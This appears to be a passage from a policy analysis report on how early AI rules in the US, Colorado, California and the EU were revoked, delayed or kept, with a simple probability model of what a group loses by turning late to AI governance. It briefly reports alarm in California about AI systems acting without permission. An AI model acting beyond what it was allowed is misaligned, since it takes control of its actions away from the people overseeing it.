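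Referendums resemble AI legislation in some ways. Freitas-Groff also found similar patterns in smaller samples of state and congressional legislation and of referendums abroad. But voters can only accept or reject a referendum as written, while legislators can keep cutting a bill until it passes. He found that policies that failed in Congress often passed later in a weaker form, as happened in California when SB 53 followed SB 1047. In some states, including California, legislators also can't freely repeal a law that voters have passed, but they can amend an ordinary AI statute in any session.

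AI rules differ from the policies he studied mainly in how much attention they get. He attributes those policies' persistence to people no longer thinking about them, but AI has stayed in the news for four years. If he is right about the cause, prominent AI rules should be less durable than the average referendum result, and obscure provisions should last longer. His hundred-year figures are also of little use for a technology that changes every few months, since a rule can stay in the statute book long after the systems it describes have disappeared. The first few years matter most for AI, which is when the losing proposals in his study did most of their catching up.

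### Rules that governments reversed or delayed

Biden's Executive Order 14110 used a Cold War law on industrial production to make developers report large training runs and the results of their safety tests. It also gave federal agencies many tasks with deadlines. The Republican Party promised to repeal the order in its 2024 election platform, and Trump could do so with a signature. In September 2024, four months before the change of president, the Commerce Department proposed a regulation to make the reporting permanent, but did not finish it. Officials would have needed a slower procedure to remove a finished regulation, and that removal could have been challenged in court.

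Executive orders are not always this fragile. Freitas-Groff mentions a study that found they are repealed even less often than the policies in his own data. But most orders are obscure, and a presidential candidate gains little by promising to cancel them.

Parts of the federal government's approach also survived the revocation. Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026), in *Between Niti and Nyaya*, trace the rules for federal agencies' own use of AI. Since December 2020, agencies have had to keep an inventory of their AI systems. A 2024 memorandum also required them to notify people affected by AI and to offer a chance to opt out, human review and appeal. The Trump administration's replacement in April 2025 kept the inventories, appeals and human oversight but removed notice and the opt-out. The inventories had unusual protection, because Trump had ordered them in his first term and Congress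 had since written them into law.

Colorado's AI Act was a statute, so the governor could not cancel it alone. It covered "high-risk" AI that companies use in decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and health care. It was the first comprehensive state law of this kind, according to Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*. Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024 despite expressing "reservations" (EPIC, *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, 2026). Attempts to amend it failed in the 2025 session.

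According to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*, legislators then postponed the law's start date from February to 30 June 2026, and the state's attorney general said he would not enforce the original law that summer while its replacement was pending. Polis signed the replacement on 14 May 2026, less than seven weeks before the old law was due to start.

According to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026), the new law removes the duties to prevent algorithmic discrimination and to carry out impact assessments. Companies must still tell people about certain automated decisions, keep records and provide for human review. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* lists Robert Rodriguez, the Senate majority leader, among the sponsors. He had also sponsored the 2024 Act and was its chief author.

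Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the change to worries about overregulation and says a bipartisan committee of legislators recommended it. Goodwin counts the EU's agreement to delay its own AI Act as one sign of those worries. The EU reached that agreement in May 2026, too late to have prompted the committee's work, so it is better evidence of shared worries than of one government following another.

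Colorado's original approach to high-risk AI was similar to the EU's, according to the National Law Review. Having two governments use the same basic design did not protect it. Companies raised similar objections in both places, and both governments retreated in the same spring.

The EU delayed its duties for high-risk AI but did not repeal them. The law that delayed them, known as the Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the duties were due to start. Duties for uses such as hiring moved by 16 months, to December 2027, and duties for AI built into regulated products moved by a year, to August 2028. The technical standards that companies were supposed to follow were not ready. The text of the duties largely remains in the law and will apply without another vote unless legislators delay it again. The Omnibus also banned AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual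 abuse material, so supporters of regulation also gained something from reopening the law.

### Rules and numbers that lasted

The 10^26 figure in Biden's order has long outlasted the order. Four weeks after he signed it, Spain's draft for the EU AI Act used the same number, though the final Act uses a lower one. SB 1047, SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Utah's HB 286 and the FRONTIER Act all used it. The first drafters to copy the number had no evidence that it worked well, since no public model was yet known to be that large.

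States had other reasons to copy the threshold. Using a familiar number avoids an argument about where to draw the line, and developers already know which of their models fall above it. A state that chose a different threshold would have to defend it to companies that had planned around the usual one. This is close to what Pierson means by the benefits of doing what others do, and the incentive gets stronger with each new law that uses the same number.

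The threshold stayed the same, but the duties attached to it ranged from filing a report under Biden's order to building a shutdown capability under SB 1047. A group that arrives late can therefore still argue about what the largest developers must do, but will find it harder to extend the rules to smaller ones. Leaving them out could become a serious gap, because developers can also improve a model's results by using more computing power each time it runs, which a training threshold doesn't count.

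The EU's duties on general-purpose models have also lasted. They had applied for almost a year when the Omnibus took effect, and it left their core in place. But duties that last may still achieve little. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) cites scholars who think the Act's supervisory bodies have too few resources to assess the evidence they are supposed to review.

One of the most durable products of Biden's order is voluntary guidance on managing the risks of generative AI, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, published in July 2024. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* calls it the "operational benchmark" for judging AI risk management. A 2025 Texas law also gives it some legal weight by letting companies that substantially follow it use that as a defence. Trump did not have to oppose the guidance when he revoked the order,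 because it imposed no duties on anyone. Companies value it because auditors and customers recognise it, and a president can't easily revoke that recognition.

### Which rules survived

The table compares six sets of duties that came under pressure.

| Rule | Form | In force when changed or reviewed? | Body responsible | Who had to comply | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Order | Yes, for 15 months | Several departments | Federal agencies and a few developers | Revoked, January 2025 |
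| Notice and opt-out for people affected by federal AI | Memorandum | Yes, for about four months | White House budget office | Federal agencies | Removed, April 2025 |
| Federal AI inventories | Order, then statute | Yes | White House budget office | Federal agencies | Kept |
| Colorado's 2024 AI Act | Statute | No | State attorney general | Developers and many businesses using AI | Replaced, May 2026 |
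| EU high-risk duties | Statute | No | National authorities, many not ready | Many companies and public bodies | Delayed by 12 to 16 months |
| EU general-purpose model duties | Statute | Yes, since August 2025 | AI Office | Model developers | Kept |

The statutes already in force survived, but those that had not yet taken effect did not survive intact. This makes sense if compliance spending turns opponents into defenders, as it did with the mercury limits. Before a law takes effect, companies can still avoid most of the cost by getting it changed, and a long preparation period gives them time to organise. Meanwhile, the people the law would help do not yet have any benefits to lose, as in Colorado, where nobody ever got a notice or an explanation under the 2024 Act.

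Six cases can't establish this, and the timing may not be the cause. Legislators tend to give the longest preparation periods to the most expensive or disputed duties, which would be vulnerable to change anyway. The two delayed or replaced statutes also covered employers, hospitals, banks and many other organisations that use AI, while the EU's general-purpose duties fall on a much smaller number of developers. The number of organisations facing a new cost may explain the results just as well as the start date. A broad rule might even be easier to change before it starts, when it has many opponents, and harder to change afterwards, when many companies have spent money complying.

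Being in a statute gave Colorado's AI rules only limited protection. The legislature needed two years to replace the Act, whereas Trump could revoke Biden's executive order in a day, but a statute is vulnerable from the start if the governor dislikes it. An executive order gives its opponents a single target, and whether it lasts depends mostly on who wins the next election.

A dedicated agency can help protect a rule, especially when the rule's opponents don't control the agency. The AI Office probably helped protect the EU's general-purpose duties, because it had staff and guidance in place while many national authorities were still preparing to supervise high-risk systems. In Colorado, the attorney general had many other laws to enforce and could decline to enforce the state's AI law. Biden's order had whole departments working on it, but they could not protect it because they answered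 to the new president.

Organised supporters made less difference than one might expect. Consumer groups and unions defended Colorado's Act, and digital rights groups campaigned against the Omnibus, but hardly anyone outside government campaigned for the federal inventories. Supporters may have prevented worse outcomes, such as a complete repeal in Colorado, but they lacked the kind of stake that the power companies acquired by having already paid.

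Freitas-Groff's explanation fits some of these cases. The inventories, the NIST guidance and the 10^26 threshold rarely made headlines, while the order and Colorado's Act were symbols that opponents could campaign against. But obscurity does little to protect a rule when a new government is already reviewing everything its predecessor did. The notice and opt-out duties were just as obscure, and the Trump administration removed them within three months of taking office.

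### When a weak rule blocks a stronger one

If a weak AI law leads to a stronger one, a group that missed the debate over the first can still influence the second. If the weak law satisfies everyone, or legally prevents anything stricter, the group may have lost its chance. The clearest example of a legal barrier is a federal ceiling on state laws. Most weak laws don't forbid stricter ones, so whether they prevent stronger laws in practice depends on how people respond.

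*Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, uses the term "governance lock-in" for a narrow rule that crowds out a broader one. Its example is regulation that covers AI's direct environmental impacts, such as the electricity data centres use, but neglects indirect ones, such as helping companies extract more oil and gas. The idea is plausible, but proving lock-in would take evidence that people wanted the broader rule and failed to get it because the narrow one existed. The study defines lock-in as making the alternatives effectively inaccessible. That does not describe most AI rules, because legislators have already amended too many of them.

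Gaikwad and colleagues interviewed nine members of North Carolina's AI Leadership Council and read 49 AI governance documents from 19 states. North Carolina agencies must already record what AI they use and notify people who may be affected, but those people have no right they can enforce, and AI-specific procedures for challenging or correcting a decision are still only advisory. Gaikwad and colleagues call the danger "legitimacy before protection", meaning that inventories and a public plan could build trust before anyone can use the system to correct a mistake. This idea can be tested, because the state's July 2026 plan gives officials dates in 2026 and 2027 for the missing steps. If the dates pass without binding procedures while public trust rises, the weak rules will look much more like a substitute for strong ones.

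SB 53 helped to weaken New York's bill, but Illinois built on it by adding audits. The states' starting positions probably explain the difference. New York's legislature had already passed a stricter bill, so using SB 53 as a model made the result weaker. Illinois legislators could start from rules that large developers had accepted and add one more requirement. If this holds elsewhere, a weak law does the most harm where a stronger proposal is close to passing, and is most useful where there is no law yet.

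Whether a weak rule is strengthened later also depends on what information it produces. Incident reports can reveal failures that the rule doesn't prevent, which gives legislators a specific reason to revise it. A published safety plan gives an auditor something to check. A general promise to use AI responsibly produces neither, so supporters who want to strengthen it have to argue the case again with little new evidence.

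Colorado's replacement law will be a good test of whether early AI rules become hard to change. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act* says the attorney general must issue rules by the same day. People refused a job or a flat will then start to learn that an automated system influenced the decision. Some will complain, and they could become the organised beneficiaries that the 2024 Act never had time to create. But legislators have been revising this law since 2024, and many will want to believe they have finished.

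## How long AI policy windows have lasted, and what missing one costs

In late November 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom wanted California's legislature to pass new AI safety rules before he left office in January. If it didn't, he said, his successor would get them through "five, six months later", as KALW's *Newsom lays out some goals for last six weeks in office* (2026) reported. By his estimate, California would lose only those months by missing the policy window. People who warn against turning to AI governance late usually have a much larger loss in mind.

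Newsom's figure is probably too low, because it depends on the next governor, Xavier Becerra, moving quickly. *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* (Wolffe, 2026) reports that four lawmakers had already drafted bills based on the experts' recommendations, and that Newsom hoped for a special session because its laws could take effect immediately. An ordinary bill signed in autumn 2027 would take effect in January 2028, so the delay could be about a year, which is still far from permanent exclusion.

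### Dates for nine windows

In the table below, a window opens when somebody publishes or introduces a text that a public body could adopt, and closes when that body adopts, rejects or drops it. For EU laws, the window closes at the political deal, since outsiders can hardly change anything afterwards.

The rows cover proposals about duties on developers of advanced AI, plus the EU's Omnibus, which reopened the AI Act as a whole. Members of Congress introduce many AI bills that never advance, so the federal rows include only the bipartisan House proposals of 2026 and texts that supporters tried to attach to a larger bill. This cutoff is a judgement, and a looser one would add several bills from 2023 and 2024.

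| Place | What was up for decision | Opened | Closed | Length | Wait until the next opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | AI Act, including general-purpose models | April 2021 | December 2023 | 32 months | 8 months |
| EU | Code of Practice | July 2024 | July 2025 | 11 months | 4 months |
| EU | Omnibus | November 2025 | May 2026 | 6 months | None by early December 2026 |
| California | SB 1047 | February 2024 | September 2024 | 8 months | 3 months |
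| California | SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | 9 months | 14 months |
| California | Bills based on the experts' 2026 recommendations | 7 December 2026 at the earliest | – | – | – |
| US federal | Ten-year block on state AI laws | May 2025 | July 2025 | Under 2 months | 4 months |
| US federal | A similar block in the defence bill | November 2025 | December 2025 | 1 month | 6 months |
| US federal | National safety duties, later the FRONTIER Act | June 2026 | January 2027, when this Congress ends | 7 months | – |

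The seven windows that had closed by early December 2026 lasted about ten months on average, or about six without the long fight over the AI Act. The next opening came after 3 to 14 months, which makes it seem that missing a window does little harm.

However, the next window was often for a different policy. Scott Wiener introduced SB 53 three months after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, but at first it contained only whistleblower protection and a public computing cluster. Supporters of SB 1047's shutdown requirement had to wait about 26 months, until December 2026, before California legislators had a realistic chance of passing something like it.

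The EU has had no good opportunity since December 2023 to restore the risk duties that Parliament wanted for smaller models. The Omnibus reopened the law, but mainly to delay parts of it. It also disappointed people who wanted weaker rules. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real".

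President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025. The next serious House proposal for national AI safety duties appeared in June 2026, more than 16 months later.

If we count only openings that suited a proposal close to the original, the three waits average just over two years, and the EU's has not ended. This average better measures what a late group loses, but it relies on three cases and on a judgement about which proposals are close enough.

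### How another dating rule changes the figures

The EU window lasted between 12 and 37 months, depending on when it opened and closed. It lasted about 12 months if it opened with ChatGPT's release, and 25 if it opened in November 2021, when Slovenia proposed the first article on general-purpose systems. It lasted 37 months if it stayed open until the Council's final vote in May 2024, though the text was effectively settled by then.

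The lengths of California's windows depend just as much on the start date chosen. The SB 1047 window lasted a year instead of eight months if it is dated from September 2023, when Senator Scott Wiener published an outline of the bill. The SB 53 window gets shorter if it is dated from July 2025, when Wiener's press release *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* announced the amendments that added the bill's main duties on AI companies. With that start date, the window lasted less than 12 weeks, and the wait after the SB 1047 veto was nine months instead of three.

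The length of the wait changes again if a window counts as open when politicians are willing to act. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, reports that Newsom revived parts of the vetoed bill that September amid alarm about AI systems acting without permission. If his order reopened the window, Californians waited 12 months after SB 53 rather than 14.

The rule in the table misses Biden's order, the main federal decision of 2023, because officials drafted it in private. Measured by attention instead, the federal window lasted about 20 months, from Sam Altman's Senate testimony in May 2023 to the order's revocation. Leicht wrote near the end of that period that the window had been "too small for the ambitions thrown at it". But he was judging what safety groups achieved, and they could have achieved little even in a long window.

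A group that already knew Wiener in 2023 had months of warning before SB 1047 appeared. Measuring the window from the day a text becomes public leaves out that time and makes it seem that latecomers have no time to act. A group that wants to amend a bill needs the dates in the table, but one that wants to find a sponsor and help write the bill has to start before the window in the table opens.

### A simple model of starting late

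Suppose that suitable windows open at random, at an average rate of *r* a year. A group turns to governance *T* years from now and needs a lead time of *L* years before it can influence a decision. The policy stops mattering *D* years from now, perhaps because companies have already built the systems it was meant to control.

The group can use only the time that is left after it has prepared, which is *D* − *T* − *L*. Multiplying this by *r* gives the number of windows it can expect. If openings are independent of one another, the chance that none occurs is *e* (about 2.718) raised to minus that number, which mathematicians write as exp(−number). So:

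**Chance of meeting a new window = 1 − exp(−*r*(*D* − *T* − *L*))**

If the group has no time left after preparing, the chance is zero.

Suitable windows open about every two years on average, so this example uses a rate of *r* = 0.5 per year, with a lead time of one year. If the policy matters for six years, a group that starts now has five usable years, in which it can expect 2.5 windows and has a 92 per cent chance of meeting at least one. A group that starts two years from now has three usable years and a 78 per cent chance, which is 14 percentage points lower.

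Delay lowers the chance of catching a window much more when time is short. If the policy matters for only three years, starting now gives a 63 per cent chance, while starting in two years gives none, because the group finishes preparing on the day the policy stops mattering. How much a delay hurts the group's chances therefore depends heavily on how soon someone expects AI to become too powerful or too widespread for the policy to help. People who agree on everything in Kingdon's framework can still disagree about whether a late pivot is worthwhile.

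A shorter lead time partly makes up for a late start. If the late group can prepare in three months, perhaps by backing someone else's bill, its chance rises from 78 to 85 per cent over six years, and from zero to 31 per cent over three years.

The formula also treats a policy as useful from the day a legislature adopts it, but many AI laws start much later. The Commission could fine providers of general-purpose models only from August 2026, almost 32 months after the EU's political deal, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). For a policy that matters for six years, adding one year for the law to take effect increases the loss caused by a two-year delay from 14 points to 23.

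### Catching a window that is already open

Many groups that turn late to AI governance do so while a window is already open. They see a bill in the news, decide that they should be involved, and hope to be ready before the vote. If windows last a year on average and are equally likely to close at any moment, the chance that a window stays open until a group is ready is exp(−*L*), where *L* is the group's preparation time in years. That chance is 78 per cent with three months of preparation and 37 per cent with twelve.

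The table has only seven closed windows, too few for more than a rough check of the model. Five lasted at least three months, but only the AI Act's lasted a year. Three months of preparation would therefore have been enough about as often as the model predicts, but a year would have been enough less often than predicted.

A group that was ready in time might also have found little left to change. Negotiators can settle the main points of a bill long before the vote, but in the model a window stays fully open until its last day.

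A bigger problem with the exponential assumption is that it treats a window as equally likely to close at any moment, when many windows close on known dates. California's legislative session has a last day, the governor has a deadline for signing bills, and a Congress ends every two years. When SB 1047 appeared in February 2024, it was already clear that the legislature had to finish with it by the end of August. A group that needed twelve months had no chance of being ready and should have started preparing for the following year's session. The assumption better suits windows opened by disasters and scandals, because nobody knows when interest will fade.

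### If later windows are worth less

A late window may be worse than an early one, because early decisions can become entrenched or opponents may be better prepared the next time. SB 53 is some evidence for this. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that the bill became weaker after lobbying by the technology industry and lost provisions on safety and liability.

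Suppose the late group can get only 70 per cent of a full policy's value from any window it meets. Over six years, its expected value falls from 78 per cent of a full policy to 54 per cent. The early group's stays at 92 per cent, so the loss from delay rises from 14 points to 37. In this example, entrenchment accounts for more of the loss than missed windows do.

That calculation is unfair to the late group because it counts a window in year five at full value for the early group but at only 70 per cent for the late group. A fairer version applies the discount only if a window opened during the two years when only the early group was ready. The chance of that is 63 per cent. If it happens, the late group loses the full value of that window, minus the 54 per cent it can still expect later. This puts the expected loss from the delay at 29 points, about twice the original 14.

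The 30 per cent discount is only an illustration. Later windows can be better, as in Illinois, which built on California's rules by adding audits. An early win can also disappear, as Biden's order did, in which case the discount should apply to the early group instead. The record of early AI rules is too mixed to assume that later windows are always worth less, but a group that wants to keep a bad rule from becoming established should use the higher figure.

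### Work that doesn't need a window

Groups also do useful policy work when no major decision is pending. The EU's ban on AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent took effect on 2 December 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that the Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines for the bans until 8 January 2027, and that organisations can submit complaints about illegal systems. There is similar work in California, where Newsom planned another executive order for the second week of December so that agencies could start preparing for laws that had not yet passed.

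A group that starts two years late loses two years of steady work, whether or not a window opens. If a year of this work is worth a share *c* of what the full policy would achieve, the group loses 2*c*. Over six years and without entrenchment, it also loses 14 percentage points from missed windows, which is the larger loss only if *c* is below 7 per cent.

At 7 per cent, about 14 years of steady work would be worth as much as the policy. A charity that submits a few consultation responses a year probably achieves less than that. A technical team whose tests lead the EU's AI Office to make a company fix a dangerous model might achieve more, particularly if the alternative is a law that only requires companies to publish their plans. With entrenchment, the threshold would rise to 19 per cent using the simple discount, or 14 per cent using the fairer one.

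The next table gives the results for different values of *D*, assuming a window opens every two years on average and the lead time is one year. Losses are in percentage points of a full policy's value.

| Years until the policy stops mattering | Chance if the group starts now | Chance if it starts in two years | Loss from missed windows | Loss if the late group's windows are worth 30% less | Missed windows cost more than lost steady work if *c* is below (no discount) |
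|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 0% | 63 | 63 | 32% |
| 4 | 78% | 39% | 38 | 50 | 19% |
| 6 | 92% | 78% | 14 | 37 | 7% |
| 10 | 99% | 97% | 2 | 31 | 1% |

For someone who thinks only the next three or four years matter, missed windows are probably the main loss from turning late, since few groups can produce a third, or even a fifth, of a major law's value each year without passing anything. Over ten years, almost everyone gets a window, and the lost years of ordinary work easily outweigh a missed one unless early rules become entrenched.

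*c* is also the hardest number in the model to estimate. There is no common unit for comparing a good consultation response with a new law, and groups have an interest in rating their own routine work highly. Steady work can also help a group use policy windows by building contacts and expertise, as Leicht hoped the AI safety institutes would, so the two costs can overlap and a group can't simply compare them.

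### Regular windows and clusters of incidents

The formula depends on windows opening independently and at random. Kingdon thought it would be a mistake to call the process random, though he did think open windows are "small and scarce". In *Predictable and Unpredictable Policy Windows*, Howlett (1998) tested for randomness in Canada by counting how often members of the federal parliament mentioned acid rain, nuclear power, capital punishment, drugs, the constitution and Native affairs between 1977 and 1992. He then used spectral analysis, which breaks a series of numbers into regular waves. If the mentions had been random, no wave would have stood out.

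All six issues showed fairly strong cycles. For example, mentions of acid rain rose and fell once or twice a year, while mentions of capital punishment had cycles of five and 30 months. This is evidence against pure randomness, but mentions in debates measure attention, not the chance of passing a law. Some of the cycles may also reflect when parliament sits.

If windows open at regular intervals, a delay matters less to a group with plenty of time and more to a group with very little. Suppose a suitable window opened exactly every two years. Over six years, a two-year delay would make no difference, because the early group's five usable years and the late group's three would both be certain to include a window. Over three years, the early group would be certain to meet a window and the late group certain to miss it, a loss of 100 points instead of 63.

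Howlett also distinguishes "spillover" windows, in which a related issue draws others into an opening that already exists. One seems to have appeared in November 2026. Lau and colleagues describe how a scandal over Nvidia's chief executive and the company's chip sales to China led members of both parties to seek stricter export controls in the annual defence bill, with four existing bills to work from. Nobody could have scheduled this opening, and it did not help people with proposals for testing models, but people who had already drafted chip rules were able to use it within weeks.

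AI incidents may also come in clusters, like the dozens that the Governor of California cited in November 2026. One break-in makes journalists and officials look for others, and similar systems tend to fail in similar ways.

If windows come in pairs but their average number stays the same, the quiet periods get longer. The early group's chance of meeting at least one window over six years falls from 92 to 71 per cent, and the late group's falls from 78 to 53 per cent. A two-year delay therefore lowers the chance by 19 points instead of 14. However, the first incident in a pair gives some warning of the second. A group that can prepare in three months may miss the window after the first incident but be ready for the one after the second, while a group that needs a year will probably miss both.

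Windows may also become more frequent as AI systems do more and cause more accidents. If their rate grows in proportion to time, but the total over the early group's five usable years stays the same, more of them open after the late group is ready. The late group's disadvantage is then only about 6 points. The incidents of 2026 are consistent with this, but one year isn't enough to establish a trend.

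### Creating windows and using those in other places

Advocates can sometimes help open a window. In AI Special Session's *Newsom*, a grassroots campaign asked Californians to press the governor to call lawmakers back before January. The campaign wanted lawmakers to pass his experts' recommendations and immediately cap the use of AI to build better AI. The experts had recommended giving the state the power to impose such a cap, but not using it yet.

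The campaign was trying to make a window open sooner, and Newsom had already done much to open it. By 1 December, according to Wolffe, it seemed more likely that Becerra would decide whether to call any special session. This fits Kingdon's comparison of advocates to surfers, though a campaign could still affect how quickly Becerra acts.

If early campaigning also creates windows, the disadvantage of starting late grows only slightly. Suppose two years of early campaigning raises the rate at which windows open afterwards by a fifth, from 0.5 to 0.6 a year. The early group's chance over six years would rise to 94 per cent, and the late group would trail it by 16 percentage points instead of 14. The effect would be larger if the early group could choose when a window opened, but even a governor struggled to do that.

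Windows in other places reduce the harm from being late much more. A group that would be equally happy with a law in any of three places, each of which has a window every two years, can expect 1.5 openings a year. Over six years, a two-year delay then loses the group about one point. In 2026, for example, a group could have worked in Connecticut. Governor Ned Lamont signed a broad AI law there even though CCIA had asked for a veto, Broadband Breakfast reports.

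But one place can't fully substitute for another. A law in Connecticut can't do what an international agreement could, and a group needs a new sponsor and new contacts in each capital. Outside politicians can block a state's bill, as the White House did in Utah. A federal ceiling would close many state windows at once, so their openings are not independent. Three places may therefore give a group much less protection than the calculation suggests.

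People keep some of their preparation when they move to a new legislature. The Information's *California Sends AI Safety Lawmaker to Congress* reported on Wiener's move to the House of Representatives. He won't need a year to learn the arguments about AI safety laws, but he will need time to learn how the House works and will start with little seniority.

### When someone else passes the policy

A group that misses a window may still get the policy it wanted, because other people may get it adopted. If there is a 40 per cent chance that they will do so without the group's help, the loss from a two-year delay over six years falls from 14 points to between 8 and 9. About 40 per cent of the narrowly defeated measures that Freitas-Groff studied were in force a century later. AI laws will have to pass much sooner than that to be useful, but many people are already trying to pass them.

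Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists several overlapping federal proposals. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, plans a bill that would let the Homeland Security Secretary order AI systems to shut down after certain catastrophic incidents. One more group asking for a shutdown power would probably change little. A group with a neglected proposal, such as SB 1047's requirement that operators of computing clusters check their customers, would lose more by being late, because there may be nobody else to propose it when a window opens.

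Competing proposals can also stop one another from passing, even when their sponsors want similar things. Crowell & Moring expect divided government to make the scope and timing of any federal law uncertain. A newcomer might therefore do more good by supporting a bill that already has sponsors from both parties than by adding another.

### Missed windows compared with a weak position

The model's least realistic assumption is that a group gets its policy whenever it meets a window. SB 1047's supporters met one and lost, and so did the companies that wanted to block state AI laws in 2025.

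In a large study of lobbying in Washington between 1999 and 2002, about 40 per cent of the issues had seen some policy change after four years. PPI, a Washington think tank, notes that policy had changed on significantly more issues after four years than after two, which supports patience. The four-year figure is roughly what one would expect if suitable windows opened every two years and supporters won in one window out of four. The match is loose, because the study covered many kinds of change and AI may move faster than the average federal issue.

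With a one-in-four chance of winning in each window, a group that starts now has a 46 per cent chance of getting its policy within six years, and one that starts two years later has a 31 per cent chance. The delay lowers the chance by 15 percentage points, about the same as before, but now even the early group will probably fail.

If the late group could double its chance of winning in each window to one in two, its overall chance would be 53 per cent, which is higher than the early group's even though the late group has two years less. Mistral's case was similar, as its political connections seem to have made up for its late start in the EU. Money alone may not be enough to double a group's chances. PPI says the lobbying study found that the side with more resources was not guaranteed to win, partly because both sides often had large resources.

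Lateness can also weaken a group if, as Leicht argued, opponents become more effective and politicians less open to advice. Suppose these changes halve the late group's chance of winning in each window, from one in four to one in eight. Its chance of getting the policy within six years then falls from 31 to 17 per cent. This 14-point loss is almost as large as the 15-point loss from having fewer windows, and the group would suffer it even if a new window opened on the day it was ready.

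That comparison depends on how far the late group's chance of winning falls. If it falls only from one in four to one in five, the extra loss is 5 points, and the missed windows matter about three times as much as that loss. There are no good measurements of how much access or credibility a group loses by arriving two years late, and some newcomers may even gain from it. A group deciding whether to pivot could learn more about this from twenty conversations with legislative staff than from a better estimate of when the next window will open.
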